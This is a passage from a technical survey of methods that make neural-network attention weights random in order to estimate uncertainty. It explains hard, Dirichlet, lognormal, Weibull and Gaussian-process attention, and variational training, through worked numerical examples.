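# Uncertainty over attention weights in neural networks: methods and effects on calibration and robustness

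## Attention weights and what uncertainty about them means

An attention layer is a component of a neural network that takes a weighted average of information from many parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. The attention weights are non-negative numbers, one for each position in the input, that sum to one. Most networks use deterministic attention, in which a fixed formula computes the weights, so the same input always gives the same weights. Since about 2014, a smaller line of research has instead drawn the weights at random each time the network runs, partly in the hope that the spread of the draws will help indicate how far to trust the result.

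### How an attention layer computes its output

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and did badly on long sentences. The new network kept one vector per source word and computed a separate weighted average of them for each word of the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network that relies on attention to relate positions to one another. Its version of the attention computation is now the usual one.

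Each input position has two vectors, a key and a value. A third vector, the query, represents the information needed at the point the network is processing. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, compare it to a question asked of the input. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The result is that position's score, and a high score means the query and key match well.

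Scores can be negative and have no fixed total, so the softmax function converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose three positions have scores 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Softmax first applies the exponential function to each score, giving unnormalised weights of roughly 7, 2 and 1. It then divides each by their sum, 10, to give attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The layer's output is the sum of the values multiplied by their attention weights. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 40, the output would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 15. Real values are vectors, and the same calculation applies to each entry.

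A network contains many such rows, one for each query in each head of each layer. Heads are copies of the attention computation that run in parallel within a layer, each with its own learned projections of queries, keys and values. The output of each layer feeds the queries, keys and values of the next. In the Transformer built by Vaswani and colleagues, the encoder, which reads the input, has six layers of eight heads. A sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore produces 6 × 8 × 20 = 960 rows of 20 weights each. Changing a row in the first layer also changes most of the rows in later layers.

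### Two senses of "distribution"

The row 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 has the form of a probability distribution because its entries are non-negative and sum to one, so it could describe a random draw that picks position one 70% of the time. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, which presents an image captioning system, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) interpret a weight either as the probability that a location is the right place to look for the next word, or as the location's share in a blend of all locations. Deterministic attention, also called soft attention, computes the blend without drawing a position. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) describes this standard output as the expected value under the row's probabilities. For the values 10, 20 and 40, the output is 15, which is the average that many random draws would approach.

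A distribution over the row itself is different because it treats the three weights as jointly unknown, so each draw is a complete row. Suppose the row is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) half the time and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) the other half. The mean row is still (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the output is 14 or 16. If the row is instead (0.95, 0.05, 0) or (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) with equal chance, the mean row is the same, but the output is 10.5 or 19.5. The two cases differ in how much the row varies around its mean, and "uncertainty about the attention weights" refers to that variation. An even row is therefore not necessarily an uncertain one. The distribution may be concentrated on weights of one third each because all three positions matter equally.

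Hard attention, which selects a single position at each draw, connects the two senses. It amounts to a distribution over rows in which only (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) can occur, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean then fully determines the spread. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) objected to this in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, because a weight with mean μ that can only be 0 or 1 has variance μ(1 − μ), so its variance is always high when μ is near one half. Stochastic Attention, a method by Yadav and colleagues, loosens this constraint by averaging several draws of a position, which shrinks the spread by an adjustable factor, though the row still determines the spread's pattern. Other methods give the row a distribution of its own.

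Randomness in the attention weights matters even when the average output is always 15, because the rest of the network is not linear. Suppose the later layers respond only to an output above 18. They do not respond to the average, 15, but if they receive one position at a time, they respond to 20 and to 40, which make up 30% of the draws. In *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) showed that passing the mean row through the network and averaging over random rows are formally different models, and that the gap between their predictions can be large. They proved a bound on this gap that depends on how sharply the rest of the network curves, and they also observed that the soft approximation, which uses the mean row, works remarkably well in practice.

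### Parameters, attention weights and output labels

A network's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, including the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. People often call parameters "weights" too, which is confusing because attention weights are computed separately for each input, while parameters are the same for every input.

One can be uncertain about a network's parameters or about its attention weights. A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution over its parameters and averages predictions over many settings of them. *Bayesian Attention Modules* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the parameters as single numbers and treats the attention weights as random variables local to each input. Uncertainty about the parameters also makes the attention weights uncertain, since a new draw of the query and key matrices changes every score and hence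 every row of weights. But a draw of parameters changes the rows of all inputs together, while a draw of attention weights for one sentence doesn't affect the next sentence.

The output label is also random. If a spam filter returns 0.8, the label is spam with probability 0.8. Fan and colleagues point out that with deterministic attention, randomness enters only at this last layer, and the filter returns the same 0.8 on every run. With random attention weights, the same message might get 0.9, then 0.65, then 0.85. The average is the prediction, and the spread provides information that the deterministic network did not.

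### Noisy data or limited knowledge

To classify that scatter, we can use the usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as defined in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Aleatoric, or data, uncertainty comes from noise in the observations, such as noise from a faulty sensor, and more data of the same sort will not remove it. Epistemic, or model, uncertainty is ignorance about which model produced the data, and enough data removes it. For example, a network that estimates distance from a photograph should have high data uncertainty for a featureless wall, however many photographs it was trained on.

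Kendall and Gal argue that epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty alone, can identify inputs that differ from the training data. So if random attention weights represent only noise in the data, there is less reason to expect their spread to widen for unfamiliar inputs.

Kendall and Gal represent epistemic uncertainty with a distribution over parameters and aleatoric uncertainty with a distribution over outputs. Attention weights are neither parameters nor outputs, and researchers have classed uncertainty about them as both epistemic and aleatoric. Heo and colleagues, who worked with medical records, use a distribution over parameters and noise on the attention scores in the same model. The distribution over parameters is the same for every patient, and they attribute it to limited knowledge, as with a rare disease. The network computes the size of the noise for each patient,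 and they attribute this noise to the data. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), on predicting electricity demand, uses nearly the same operation, adding Gaussian noise with a learned scale to the scores before the softmax, but presents it as a way to capture epistemic uncertainty.

A third paper, *UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), falls outside this disagreement, although it describes its method as injecting epistemic uncertainty into attention. The method runs the network several times with dropout, which switches off random units. It measures how much each token's vector varies between runs and uses that variation to damp the attention scores, so attention responds to uncertainty that arises elsewhere. Calling this uncertainty epistemic follows Kendall and Gal's approach, because dropout is a common stand-in for a distribution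 over parameters.

If every input has its own random row of attention weights, more training data need not shrink the spread of a given row to zero, because each new sentence adds its own unknown row and bears on the others only through the parameters that set their distribution. This might seem to settle the matter in favour of Heo and colleagues, but a bilingual reader could easily tell which source word a translated word came from, so that uncertainty is hardly irreducible chance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and cannot be reduced by any amount of data from the deployment distribution, yet can be removed by a single observation of another kind. Word alignment seems a fair candidate for this category, though the theorem concerns predictions in general and not attention.

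The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how the problem is set up. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly concedes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the difficulty to researchers having only two terms for many concepts.

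Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that two definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give nearly opposite results. Suppose a model has narrowed a yes-or-no question to two hypotheses, "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many remain. They also cite Mucsányi and colleagues, who estimated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately with a wide range of methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Correlations this high give little ground for saying that a method captures one kind and not the other.

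Experiments on the inputs run into the same difficulty. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) tests whether uncertainty rises where the input becomes ambiguous by adding Gaussian noise to 12 of the 256 patches of a small photograph and mapping the uncertainty at each patch before and after. A rise at the noisy patches could reflect data uncertainty, because they are harder to read, or limited knowledge, because they are unlike the clean patches of ordinary photographs. The spread in Stochastic Attention is also hard to classify, because Yadav and colleagues set its size to match the deterministic network's errors on held-out data, and those errors can come from either source. I would therefore not put much weight on the label a paper uses, but one can measure how the spread behaves on noisy and on unfamiliar inputs.

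### From hard attention to Bayesian attention

Work in 2014 by Mnih and colleagues and by Ba and colleagues used random attention to recognise objects in images. Xu and colleagues then extended it to captioning. The hard variant of their system picked one region of the image at random for each word it wrote. Hard attention was difficult to train and, with a few exceptions, less accurate than soft attention, and most researchers stayed with the soft version.

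Deng and colleagues returned to the idea through an older one from translation, latent alignment, in which a hidden variable records which input position, or which mixture of positions, produced each output. In Bayesian terms, the prior is the distribution of this variable before one takes the observed output into account, and the posterior is its distribution afterwards. Suppose the prior over three source words is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the French word that appeared has probability 0.1 if it came from the first source word, 0.6 if from the second and 0.2 if from the third. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.07, 0.12 and 0.02, and dividing by their sum, 0.21, gives a posterior of about 0.33, 0.57 and 0.10. After one sees the translation, the best guess changes from the first word to the second. Bahdanau and colleagues had explicitly chosen not to treat alignment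 as a hidden variable, because computing the weights directly made the whole network trainable by ordinary gradient methods.

Deng and colleagues tried both a distribution over single positions and one over whole rows. Fan and colleagues (2020) used the second approach in their Bayesian attention modules. They drew random positive numbers for the unnormalised weights and divided them by their sum, which keeps gradient training possible. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), by largely the same group, extended this method by linking the random weights of successive layers into one hierarchy. It also described how to convert existing networks, including trained ones, to the new form.

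Zhang and colleagues claim four benefits over deterministic attention and over earlier random attention. The first is higher accuracy, on the grounds, already given in the 2020 paper, that a single random output layer is often too little to model complicated dependencies in data. The second is better uncertainty estimation, commonly judged by calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The third is better generalisation under domain shift, which means that the test data come from a different source than the training data, as when a network trained on newspaper text has to handle questions from a web forum. The fourth is robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make the model err. For example, replacing a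 word in a film review with a synonym might change a classifier's verdict from positive to negative.

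## Choosing a distribution for the weights

Each row of attention weights drawn from the distribution should consist of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The network must also be able to train using gradients, the rates at which its error changes as each parameter changes. The gradients must therefore pass through the random draw to reach the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The designs below mostly meet both requirements. They differ more in what sets the spread of the distribution and whether that spread can change from one input to the next.

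The usual way to pass gradients through a draw is reparameterisation, which writes the draw as a smooth function of the parameters and of noise from a fixed distribution. Suppose a draw equals μ + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If ε is 1.3, raising μ by 0.01 raises the draw by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises it by 0.013. Backpropagation can then handle the draw like any other calculation in the network.

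### Distributions on the weights themselves

Hard attention draws its single position from a categorical distribution. Every draw is a valid row of attention weights, but gradients do not pass through the sampling step. Suppose the network draws a uniform number between 0 and 1 and selects position one whenever the number is below that position's probability, 0.7. Lowering the probability to 0.69 changes the selection only if the number falls between those two values. For a fixed number, the selection's rate of change with respect to the probability is zero almost everywhere, so training needs a noisier gradient estimate, usually REINFORCE.

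Heo and colleagues suggest that selecting positions makes more sense for translation, where most of the input is irrelevant to any one word, than for clinical prediction, where most variables matter. Hard attention ranked last on all six of their prediction tasks from patient records, though on one it trailed deterministic attention by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each sample from a Dirichlet distribution is a complete row of attention weights. The distribution has one positive parameter α per position, and the density of a row is proportional to the product of its weights, each raised to the power α − 1. If A is the sum of the parameters, the mean weight of a position is m = α/A and its variance is m(1 − m)/(A + 1). Parameters of 7, 2 and 1 give a mean row of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 for the first weight. Parameters of 70, 20 and 10 give the same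 mean row but reduce that standard deviation to about 0.05. The overall spread can therefore change without changing the mean row, which is not possible with hard attention. But a single A sets the spread for the whole row. The variance also still contains the factor m(1 − m), which Heo and colleagues objected to in hard attention, so weights with means near one half vary the most.

Fan and colleagues did not use the Dirichlet because, they write, it is not reparameterisable and so does not suit training by gradient descent. This slightly overstates the difficulty. Training is less convenient because no simple formula turns noise from a fixed distribution into a Dirichlet draw, but numerical methods can compute gradients through one, and Deng and colleagues trained a model with Dirichlet weights.

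A Gaussian distribution placed directly on the weights has the opposite problem. Gradients pass through easily because each weight is μ + σε, but the draws are not valid attention weights. Fan and colleagues criticize earlier work by Bahuleyan and colleagues for this, because its weights could be negative and did not sum to one. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight is negative in about 16% of draws. With invalid weights, the output is no longer an average of the values. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.05 on the values 10, 20 and 40 give an output of 8, which is below all three values.

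### Gaussian noise on the scores

The softmax turns any scores into a valid row of attention weights, so many designs add noise to the scores. If a position has score φ, its unnormalised weight becomes exp(φ + σε), where ε is noise drawn separately for each position and σ sets its scale. The layer then divides each weight by the sum. Gradients can pass through this calculation because every step is smooth.

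*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* uses this form with a single learned σ. It starts at 0.01, so each unnormalised weight initially varies by about 1%. In the row 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, the first weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the network starts out almost deterministic. The training procedure caps the size of the gradients to keep the network stable.

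Fan and colleagues describe one of their two options quite differently, as drawing the unnormalised weights from a lognormal distribution. A lognormal number is the exponential of a Gaussian one, and they draw it as

S = exp(φ) × exp(σε − σ²/2).

The term −σ²/2 corrects for the fact that the exponential stretches upward moves more than downward ones, so the average of S is exactly exp(φ), the unnormalised weight of deterministic attention. If every position shares the same σ, the factor exp(−σ²/2) is common to the whole row and cancels when the layer divides by the sum, leaving the softmax of scores with Gaussian noise. The load-forecasting paper and the lognormal version of Bayesian attention modules therefore use the same family of distributions over rows. Fan and colleagues set σ by hand as a global constant and regularise the distribution towards a prior during training, while the load-forecasting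 network learns σ along with its other parameters.

### Weibull draws

The other option in Bayesian attention modules is the Weibull distribution, which also covers the positive numbers. Its scale λ sets how large the draws are, and its shape k sets how tightly they cluster. If ε is uniform noise between 0 and 1, a draw is

S = λ × (−ln(1 − ε))^(1/k).

The mean is λΓ(1 + 1/k), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Fan and colleagues set λ = exp(φ)/Γ(1 + 1/k), so that the mean is again exp(φ).

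For example, suppose a row has unnormalised weights of 7, 2 and 1, a shape of k = 10, and noise values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For the first position, −ln(1 − 0.1) is 0.1054, and its tenth root is 0.7985. Dividing by Γ(1.1) = 0.9514 gives 0.8393, so the unnormalised weight falls from 7 to about 5.88. The same calculation gives the other two weights.

| Position | Mean unnormalised weight | Noise | Multiplier | Drawn unnormalised weight | Drawn attention weight |
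|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.8393 | 5.88 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0133 | 2.03 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1426 | 1.14 | 0.13 |

With the values 10, 20 and 40, this row gives an output of about 16, where deterministic attention gives 15.

The multiplier depends on the noise and on k, and the score plays no part in it. Every unnormalised weight therefore has the same spread relative to its mean. The variance of a Weibull draw is λ²[Γ(1 + 2/k) − Γ(1 + 1/k)²]. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes λ and leaves

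relative spread = √(Γ(1 + 2/k)/Γ(1 + 1/k)² − 1).

For k = 10, the standard deviation is about 12% of the mean, so unnormalised weights with means 7, 2 and 1 have standard deviations of about 0.84, 0.24 and 0.12. The ratio is 100% for k = 1 and about 1.3% for k = 100. The layer becomes ordinary deterministic attention as k goes to infinity, or as σ goes to zero in the lognormal version.

The normalised attention weights differ in relative spread. The first unnormalised weight makes up most of the sum, so when it rises, the sum rises too, and dividing by the sum cancels much of the increase. A first-order approximation gives standard deviations of about 0.031, 0.026 and 0.014 for the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, or roughly 5%, 13% and 14% of their means. Dividing by a random sum also shifts the averages slightly. Over many draws, the first weight averages about 0.698, compared with 0.7 under deterministic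 attention.

The logarithm of a Weibull draw is the score φ, plus (1/k) × ln(−ln(1 − ε)), plus a constant that cancels. Like the previous design, this adds noise to the scores, but the noise is skewed and extends further down than up. With a small spread, the choice between the two hardly matters. For example, lognormal draws with σ = 0.12, taken at the same percentiles of the noise, also give a row of 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. The choice matters more with a large spread. If both have a relative spread of 100%, a Weibull draw falls below a tenth of its mean, nearly switching the position off, about 10% of the time, compared with only about 1% for a lognormal draw. Fan and colleagues, however, chose the two families mainly because both give training objectives that are simple to optimise.

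### Letting the spread depend on the input

A global k or σ is limited because the resulting distribution of a row of attention weights contains no information beyond the scores. If two patients produce the row 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, that row varies by the same amount for both, even if one patient's readings are clean and the other's are full of gaps. The final predictions may still vary by different amounts, since the values and the later layers differ.

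Heo and colleagues remove this limitation by having the network compute a mean and a standard deviation for each score. Both come from the same layer, through separate sets of parameters, and the network outputs the logarithm of the variance so that the variance is always positive. Blood pressure readings in two records can then have the same mean score but standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Training requires no labels for the standard deviations, because it adjusts them along with everything else according to how well the predictions fit.

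They built this into RETAIN, a recurrent network for medical records that has two sets of weights. One set covers the time steps and goes through a softmax. The other covers the individual features, such as heart rate and temperature, and goes through the tanh function, which gives numbers between −1 and 1. The feature weights can therefore be negative and needn't sum to one, so they are attention weights only in a loose sense.

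Strength and uncertainty are also fully separate only in the scores, not in the weights, because tanh is steep near zero and flat far from it. Noise of 0.1 moves the weight by about 0.1 when the score is near 0, but by about 0.007 when the score is near 2. With the same noise, a strong weight therefore varies less than a moderate one. The network can raise the noise to compensate, which it cannot do with hard attention.

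To test whether input-dependent variance helps, Heo and colleagues also trained a version whose variance is the same for every input. They compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. The input-dependent version scored higher on five of the six tasks, for example 0.905 against 0.890 for predicting whether a patient was recovering from surgery and 0.783 against 0.776 for mortality. The two tied at 0.802 on sepsis. Heo and colleagues call the fixed version significantly worse, but all the gaps except the one for surgery are smaller than their reported margins of error, which range from 0.01 to 0.03 over five splits of the data. The results are therefore weak evidence about accuracy, although their direction is fairly consistent.

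Bayesian attention belief networks keep the Weibull distribution and make k depend on the input. Zhang and colleagues define the two parameters at each layer as

k = ρ × ln(1 + exp(f₁(h))) + exp(φ)

λ = σ × ln(1 + exp(f₂(h))) + exp(φ)/Γ(1 + 1/k).

Here f₁ and f₂ are small linear layers, and the constants ρ and σ balance the two parts (this σ is not a standard deviation). The vector h starts as the first layer's attention weights, before any randomness enters, and passes through a further chain of small layers. Zhang and colleagues found that performance was often unstable without this path.

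The exp(φ) term in the formula for k matters most. If ρ and σ are zero, the shape parameters equal the unnormalised weights 7, 2 and 1, and the relative spreads are about 17%, 52% and 100%. Strongly attended positions therefore vary less in relative terms, although the three standard deviations are nearly equal, at about 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0.

Strength and uncertainty are therefore linked again, though by a different rule from that of hard attention. The ρ term doesn't remove the link, because it is never negative and so can only raise k, which makes the draws vary less. A position with exp(φ) = 7 can't have a relative spread above 17%, however uncertain its weight should be. This limits a model meant to represent positions that matter a lot but have very uncertain weights.

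The network can partly avoid it by changing the overall level of the scores. Adding 2.3 to all three scores multiplies the unnormalised weights by about ten, to 70, 20 and 10. Deterministic attention still gives the same row, because the common factor cancels. In the belief network, the shapes also become 70, 20 and 10, and the relative spreads shrink to about 2%, 6% and 12%. The overall level of the scores therefore controls how uncertain the whole row is, which allows the network to represent uncertainty about one input and not another. However, a network trained with deterministic attention starts its conversion with a more or less arbitrary spread, because its training did not favour any particular level.

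In practice, the draws are also narrower than the formulas imply. Zhang and colleagues had numerical problems when drawing noise from the full range between 0 and 1, so they drew it from 0.1 to 0.9 instead. This removes the tails, which has the largest effect when k is small. At k = 1, the relative spread drops from 100% to about 68% and the mean falls by about 17%, so weakly attended positions get somewhat less weight on average than their scores would give them.

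Zhang and colleagues use a gamma distribution as the prior on the unnormalised weights. Dividing the gamma draws by their sum gives a Dirichlet prior on the normalised row, provided the gammas share the same rate parameter. The model draws its weights from a Weibull because it resembles the gamma and is easier to reparameterise. The gamma shapes come from a softmax applied to a function of the keys. If that softmax runs over the positions, as in ordinary attention, the shapes sum to A = 1, and a weight with a prior mean of 0.7 has a standard deviation of about 0.32. This prior is very loose and favours rows in which a few positions take nearly all the weight.

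### Gaussian-process attention

Another line of work puts a distribution on the layer's output instead of the weights. It uses Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and their covariances are given by a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. Observing the function at one input reduces the uncertainty at similar inputs. For example, if the kernel gives every input a variance of 1, then after one exact observation, the variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 at an input whose kernel value with the observed one is 0.9, and 0.99 at an input whose kernel value is 0.1.

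The cost of exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of inputs, because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per input. A sparse variational Gaussian process avoids this by summarising the function through its values at a smaller number s of inducing points. The network learns a mean m and a covariance S for those values. Writing K with two subscripts for the table of kernel values between two sets of points, with x for the inputs and z for the inducing points, the approximate posterior is Gaussian with

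mean = K_xz K_zz⁻¹ m

covariance = K_xx − K_xz K_zz⁻¹ (K_zz − S) K_zz⁻¹ K_zx.

For N inputs and s inducing points, the number of operations is then proportional to Ns². With 1,000 inputs and 32 inducing points, that is about a million operations, compared with about a billion for the exact method.

Like attention, the formula for the mean multiplies a table of similarities by a list of values. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) describes kernel attention as replacing the attention matrix with a matrix of kernel values. Sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), which Chen and Li introduced in 2023, also interprets the result as a posterior mean. The queries are the inputs x, the keys are the inducing points z, and the values stand for K_zz⁻¹ m. The second formula gives a covariance for the outputs, which ordinary attention lacks. Each entry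 of the output vector has its own Gaussian process. Where the deterministic layer returned 15, an SGPA layer might return a Gaussian with mean 15 and standard deviation 2, and pass a draw from it to the next layer. Gaussian draws are easy to reparameterise, so gradients can pass through them.

This procedure never samples a row of attention weights. The input determines the kernel values, which needn't sum to one. We can tell from an output standard deviation of 2 that the result is uncertain, but not whether the uncertainty concerns the first position, the third or all of them. This may not matter for judging how far to trust a prediction, but attaching uncertainty to a particular word or reading requires one of the earlier designs.

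Chen, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, argue for modelling uncertainty in the outputs. They write that distributions over a Transformer's parameters can underfit the data, and repeat Chen and Li's criticism that experiments with random attention matrices used settings that may be too restrictive for complex problems. That criticism is about how people had tested random attention weights, and is no reason to expect them to fail in other settings.

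SGPA also requires a symmetric kernel, which *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration* notes can restrict what the model is able to represent. The similarity of position one to position two must equal that of position two to position one, so the layer uses the same matrix to produce queries and keys. Ordinary attention doesn't have this constraint. In "the cat slept because it was tired", for example, the word "it" may need a lot of information from "cat", while "cat" needs little from "it". *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* presents the shared matrix as a simplification found in standard self-attention and cites Vaswani and colleagues, but their Transformer learns separate projections for queries and keys.

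Chen and colleagues restore the asymmetry with two Gaussian processes per layer. Suppose an attention matrix K has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). It is asymmetric, since word one gives word two a weight of 0.1 and receives 0.6 from it. Multiplying K by its transpose Kᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) gives two symmetric matrices:

- KKᵀ has rows (0.82, 0.58) and (0.58, 0.52), and compares words by where they attend.
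- KᵀK has rows (1.17, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.17), and compares words by which other words attend to them.

Each is a valid kernel for a Gaussian process. The layer samples an output from each process and either adds or concatenates the two samples.

The same construction reduces the computation the layer needs. A singular value decomposition breaks K into patterns of attention, each with a singular value that measures how much it contributes. Chen and colleagues use the s largest patterns in place of inducing points. The matrix to invert then has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so inverting it takes only s reciprocals, whereas a general matrix of that size takes a number of steps proportional to s³. They also avoid computing the full attention matrix by having the layer learn its projections directly, with an extra term in the training objective that pushes the projections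 towards the true patterns. Computation grows linearly with the length of the sequence, while that of SGPA grows with its square. However, how closely the projections match the attention matrix depends on how well the extra term is trained.

In an ordinary sparse Gaussian process, part of the covariance measures what the inducing points fail to cover, and it raises the variance at inputs unlike any of them. Chen and colleagues drop this part as a further approximation. They argue that a few patterns account for nearly all of a typical attention matrix, so that the remainder is small, and they report a numerical check. The variance then comes entirely from the learned covariance of the s patterns, so an input outside those patterns doesn't automatically receive a larger variance.

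*Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* makes attention asymmetric by using two correlated Gaussian processes. Attention becomes their cross-covariance, meaning the covariance of one process at position i with the other at position j, which can change when i and j swap. For example, if weather moves from a western town to an eastern one, today's temperature in the west helps predict tomorrow's in the east more than today's in the east helps predict tomorrow's in the west. The joint covariance matrix of the two processes is still symmetric, as the theory requires, but the block that links them need not be. The layer has to model both processes and their relation. Because the exact version scales poorly, the paper also derives a sparse approximation.

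*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, from October 2026, focuses on reducing computation and keeps the symmetric kernel. It uses random Fourier features, which replace each input with a short list of randomly chosen waves evaluated at that input. The dot product of two such lists approximates the kernel value, and the approximation improves with more waves. The layer can then combine the features with the values first, without ever building the full table. For 1,000 positions, the table would have a million entries, while 64 features per position make 64,000. The random choice of waves is used to approximate the kernel and is separate from the uncertainty the Gaussian process assigns to the output.

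### The options side by side

In the table, φ is a score, ε is noise, and "gradients" means gradients through the draw itself.

| Option | What the layer draws | Valid weights? | Gradients? | What sets the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical (hard attention) | One position, with probability w | Yes | No | The row itself: variance w(1 − w) |
| Dirichlet | A row with parameters α summing to A | Yes | Only by numerical methods | A, one number per row |
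| Gaussian on the weights | μ + σε | No | Yes | σ |
| Gaussian noise on the scores, or normalised lognormal | exp(φ + σε), divided by the row's sum | Yes | Yes | One σ, set by hand or learned |
| Uncertainty-aware attention | Scores with mean μ(x) and deviation σ(x), then softmax or tanh | With softmax only | Yes | σ(x), computed for each input |
| Weibull, global k | exp(φ) times a random multiplier, divided by the row's sum | Yes | Yes | One k, set by hand |
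| Weibull, input-dependent k | As above, with exp(φ) as part of k | Yes | Yes | The scores and a small added network |
| Gaussian-process attention | The layer's output | Draws no weights | Yes | The kernel and a learned covariance |

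## Training a network with random attention weights

A network with deterministic attention computes one probability for the correct output, and training adjusts the parameters to raise it. With random attention weights, that probability is an average over every set of weights the network might draw. Calculating this average usually takes too much computation, so most methods maximise a lower bound on its logarithm.

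### The average and its lower bound

In the earlier translation example, the prior over three source words was 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the observed French word had probability 0.1, 0.6 or 0.2 depending on which source word produced it. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the prior, is 0.21, and its logarithm is −1.56. With hard attention over a 20-word sentence, computing this average for one row takes 20 evaluations of the rest of the network. Rows in later layers depend on draws in earlier ones, so the number of combinations multiplies, and the 960 rows of the six-layer Transformer would require up to 20⁹⁶⁰ evaluations. If the weights are continuous, the average becomes an integral that generally has no formula.

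A variational distribution q avoids this. It can be any distribution over the weights that is easy to sample and is positive only where the prior is. Write w for the weights, y for the observed output and p(w) for the prior, and leave out the input, on which everything depends. Multiplying and dividing by q(w) gives

log p(y) = log Σ p(w) p(y|w) = log Σ q(w) × [p(w) p(y|w) / q(w)].

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

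log p(y) ≥ Σ q(w) log p(y|w) − Σ q(w) log[q(w)/p(w)].

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is the expected log-likelihood, which is high when q favours weights that make the observed output likely. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the prior, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence of q from the posterior, so the bound is exact when q equals the posterior.

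| Choice of q | Expected log-likelihood | Divergence from prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −1.87 | 0 | −1.87 |
| The posterior: 0.33, 0.57, 0.10 | −1.21 | 0.35 | −1.56 |

Deng and colleagues point out that hard attention is the case in the first row, where q is the prior. This makes the bound loose and pushes the weights towards certainty. Suppose a network receives the same input twice. The first output has probability 0.6 if it came from position one and 0.1 if it came from position two, and the second has probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. An even split between the positions gives a total log-likelihood of −2.25, compared with −2.81 for always choosing position one. But the hard-attention bound is a weighted average of −2.81 for position one and −3.00 for position two, so it is highest when position one has all the probability.

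Their translation experiments fit this account. The entropy of the attention distribution, which is zero when one position has all the probability, was 0.05 for hard attention and 0.82 for a model trained on the exact average. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 7.37 for hard attention and 6.34 for the exact model. A model trained on the ELBO with a separate q that took the whole translation as input had a perplexity of 6.08, slightly better than the exact model's.

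### Two ways to estimate the gradient

The expected log-likelihood is still an average over q, so in practice training estimates its gradient from one draw. REINFORCE, the usual method for hard attention, estimates the gradient as

(log p(y|w) − B) × gradient of log q(w),

where B is a baseline, a number that does not depend on the draw. Subtracting B leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the gradient of log q(w) averages to zero.

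The baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimates. In the translation example with q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the true gradient with respect to the first position's score is −0.30, because attending to either of the other two positions gives the French word a higher probability. Without a baseline, the estimate is −0.69, 0.36 or 1.13, depending on which position the network draws. These estimates have the right average, but their standard deviation is 0.63, about twice the size of the gradient, and two of the three have the wrong sign. With B set to the expected log-likelihood, −1.87, the estimates become −0.13, −0.95 and −0.19. All three have the right sign, and the standard deviation falls to 0.33.

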